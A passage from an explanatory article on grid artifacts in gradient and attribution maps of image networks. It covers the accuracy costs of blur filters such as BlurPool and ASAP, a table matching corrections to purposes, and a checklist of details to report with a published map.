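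The paper's text also presents other results more favourably than its tables support. The filters lowered mean average precision on the 14 findings by almost 6 points, and lowered accuracy under every recipe tried there, although the paper describes performance as preserved. The paper also reports that the built-in maps localise better than Grad-CAM. They do concentrate more attribution inside the boxes on the pneumonia images, but the built-in map had an overlap of 9.6%, against 22.9% for Grad-CAM on the same ASAP network.

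Part of the loss may come from starting the X-ray networks with weights already fitted to ordinary strided layers, much like those of the ResNet-34 that lost 20 points when Herdt and colleagues blurred its inputs. The loss was smaller when Arya and colleagues trained B-cos ResNet-50s on ImageNet from random weights. Accuracy was 72.2% for the strided network, 71.3% with BlurPool and 70.7% with ASAP, each from a single run.

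The example maps look much cleaner with either filter, but Arya and colleagues did not measure the grid. Blurs also do not remove all sensitivity to position. Azulay and Weiss found that, in networks with Zhang's blurs, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the label of an unusual photograph.

### Choosing a correction

The correction should suit the question the map is meant to answer. If the grid comes from the display or mask settings, adjusting them is enough, without changing the gradient. If the network itself responds unevenly, the choice of correction depends on whether that unevenness is of interest.

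| Purpose | Suitable choice | What the map then explains |
|---|---|---|
| Find the pixels where a tiny change has most effect | The uncorrected signed gradient | The original network, pixel by pixel |
| Show which region supports a prediction | A low-pass filter on the signed gradient | The original network's response to soft spots |
| Remove the grid but keep fine detail | The average over shifted copies of the image | The average of the network over those shifts |
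| Explore a hidden layer quickly | An averaged backward pass | Neither the original network nor a blurred one exactly |
| Study a hidden layer closely | A trained surrogate | The surrogate, which may differ from the original for single pixels |
| Build a new system with readable maps | Blurred subsampling from the start of training | The new network |
| Remove squares made by enlargement or masks | Different display or mask settings | The original network, as far as the method allows |

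A low-pass filter also removes fine patterns that the network has learned, such as a response to JPEG blocks, so the shift test should come before any filtering.

### What to report with a published map

A reader can judge a corrected map only if its caption or methods section includes the following:

- The exact implementation of the network, the input size and the strides, since two versions of "ResNet-50" can have different grids and offsets.
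- The attribution method, with its baseline, layer, propagation rules or mask settings.
- The enlargement rule and the shift between drawn and true centres.
- The correction and its place in the calculation, especially whether it came before or after taking absolute values or multiplying by the image.
- The cut-off or blur width in pixels, and the score and images used to choose it.
- The uncorrected map of the same image, and the phase means before and after correction.
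- For a changed network, its accuracy, and its output for the image shown next to the original network's output.
- The function that the map explains, in one sentence.

For a filtered gradient map of the dog, that sentence could be: "The map shows how strongly the original ResNet-50's 'pomeranian' score responds to faint spots of light about 25 pixels wide, but cannot show differences between neighbouring pixels."
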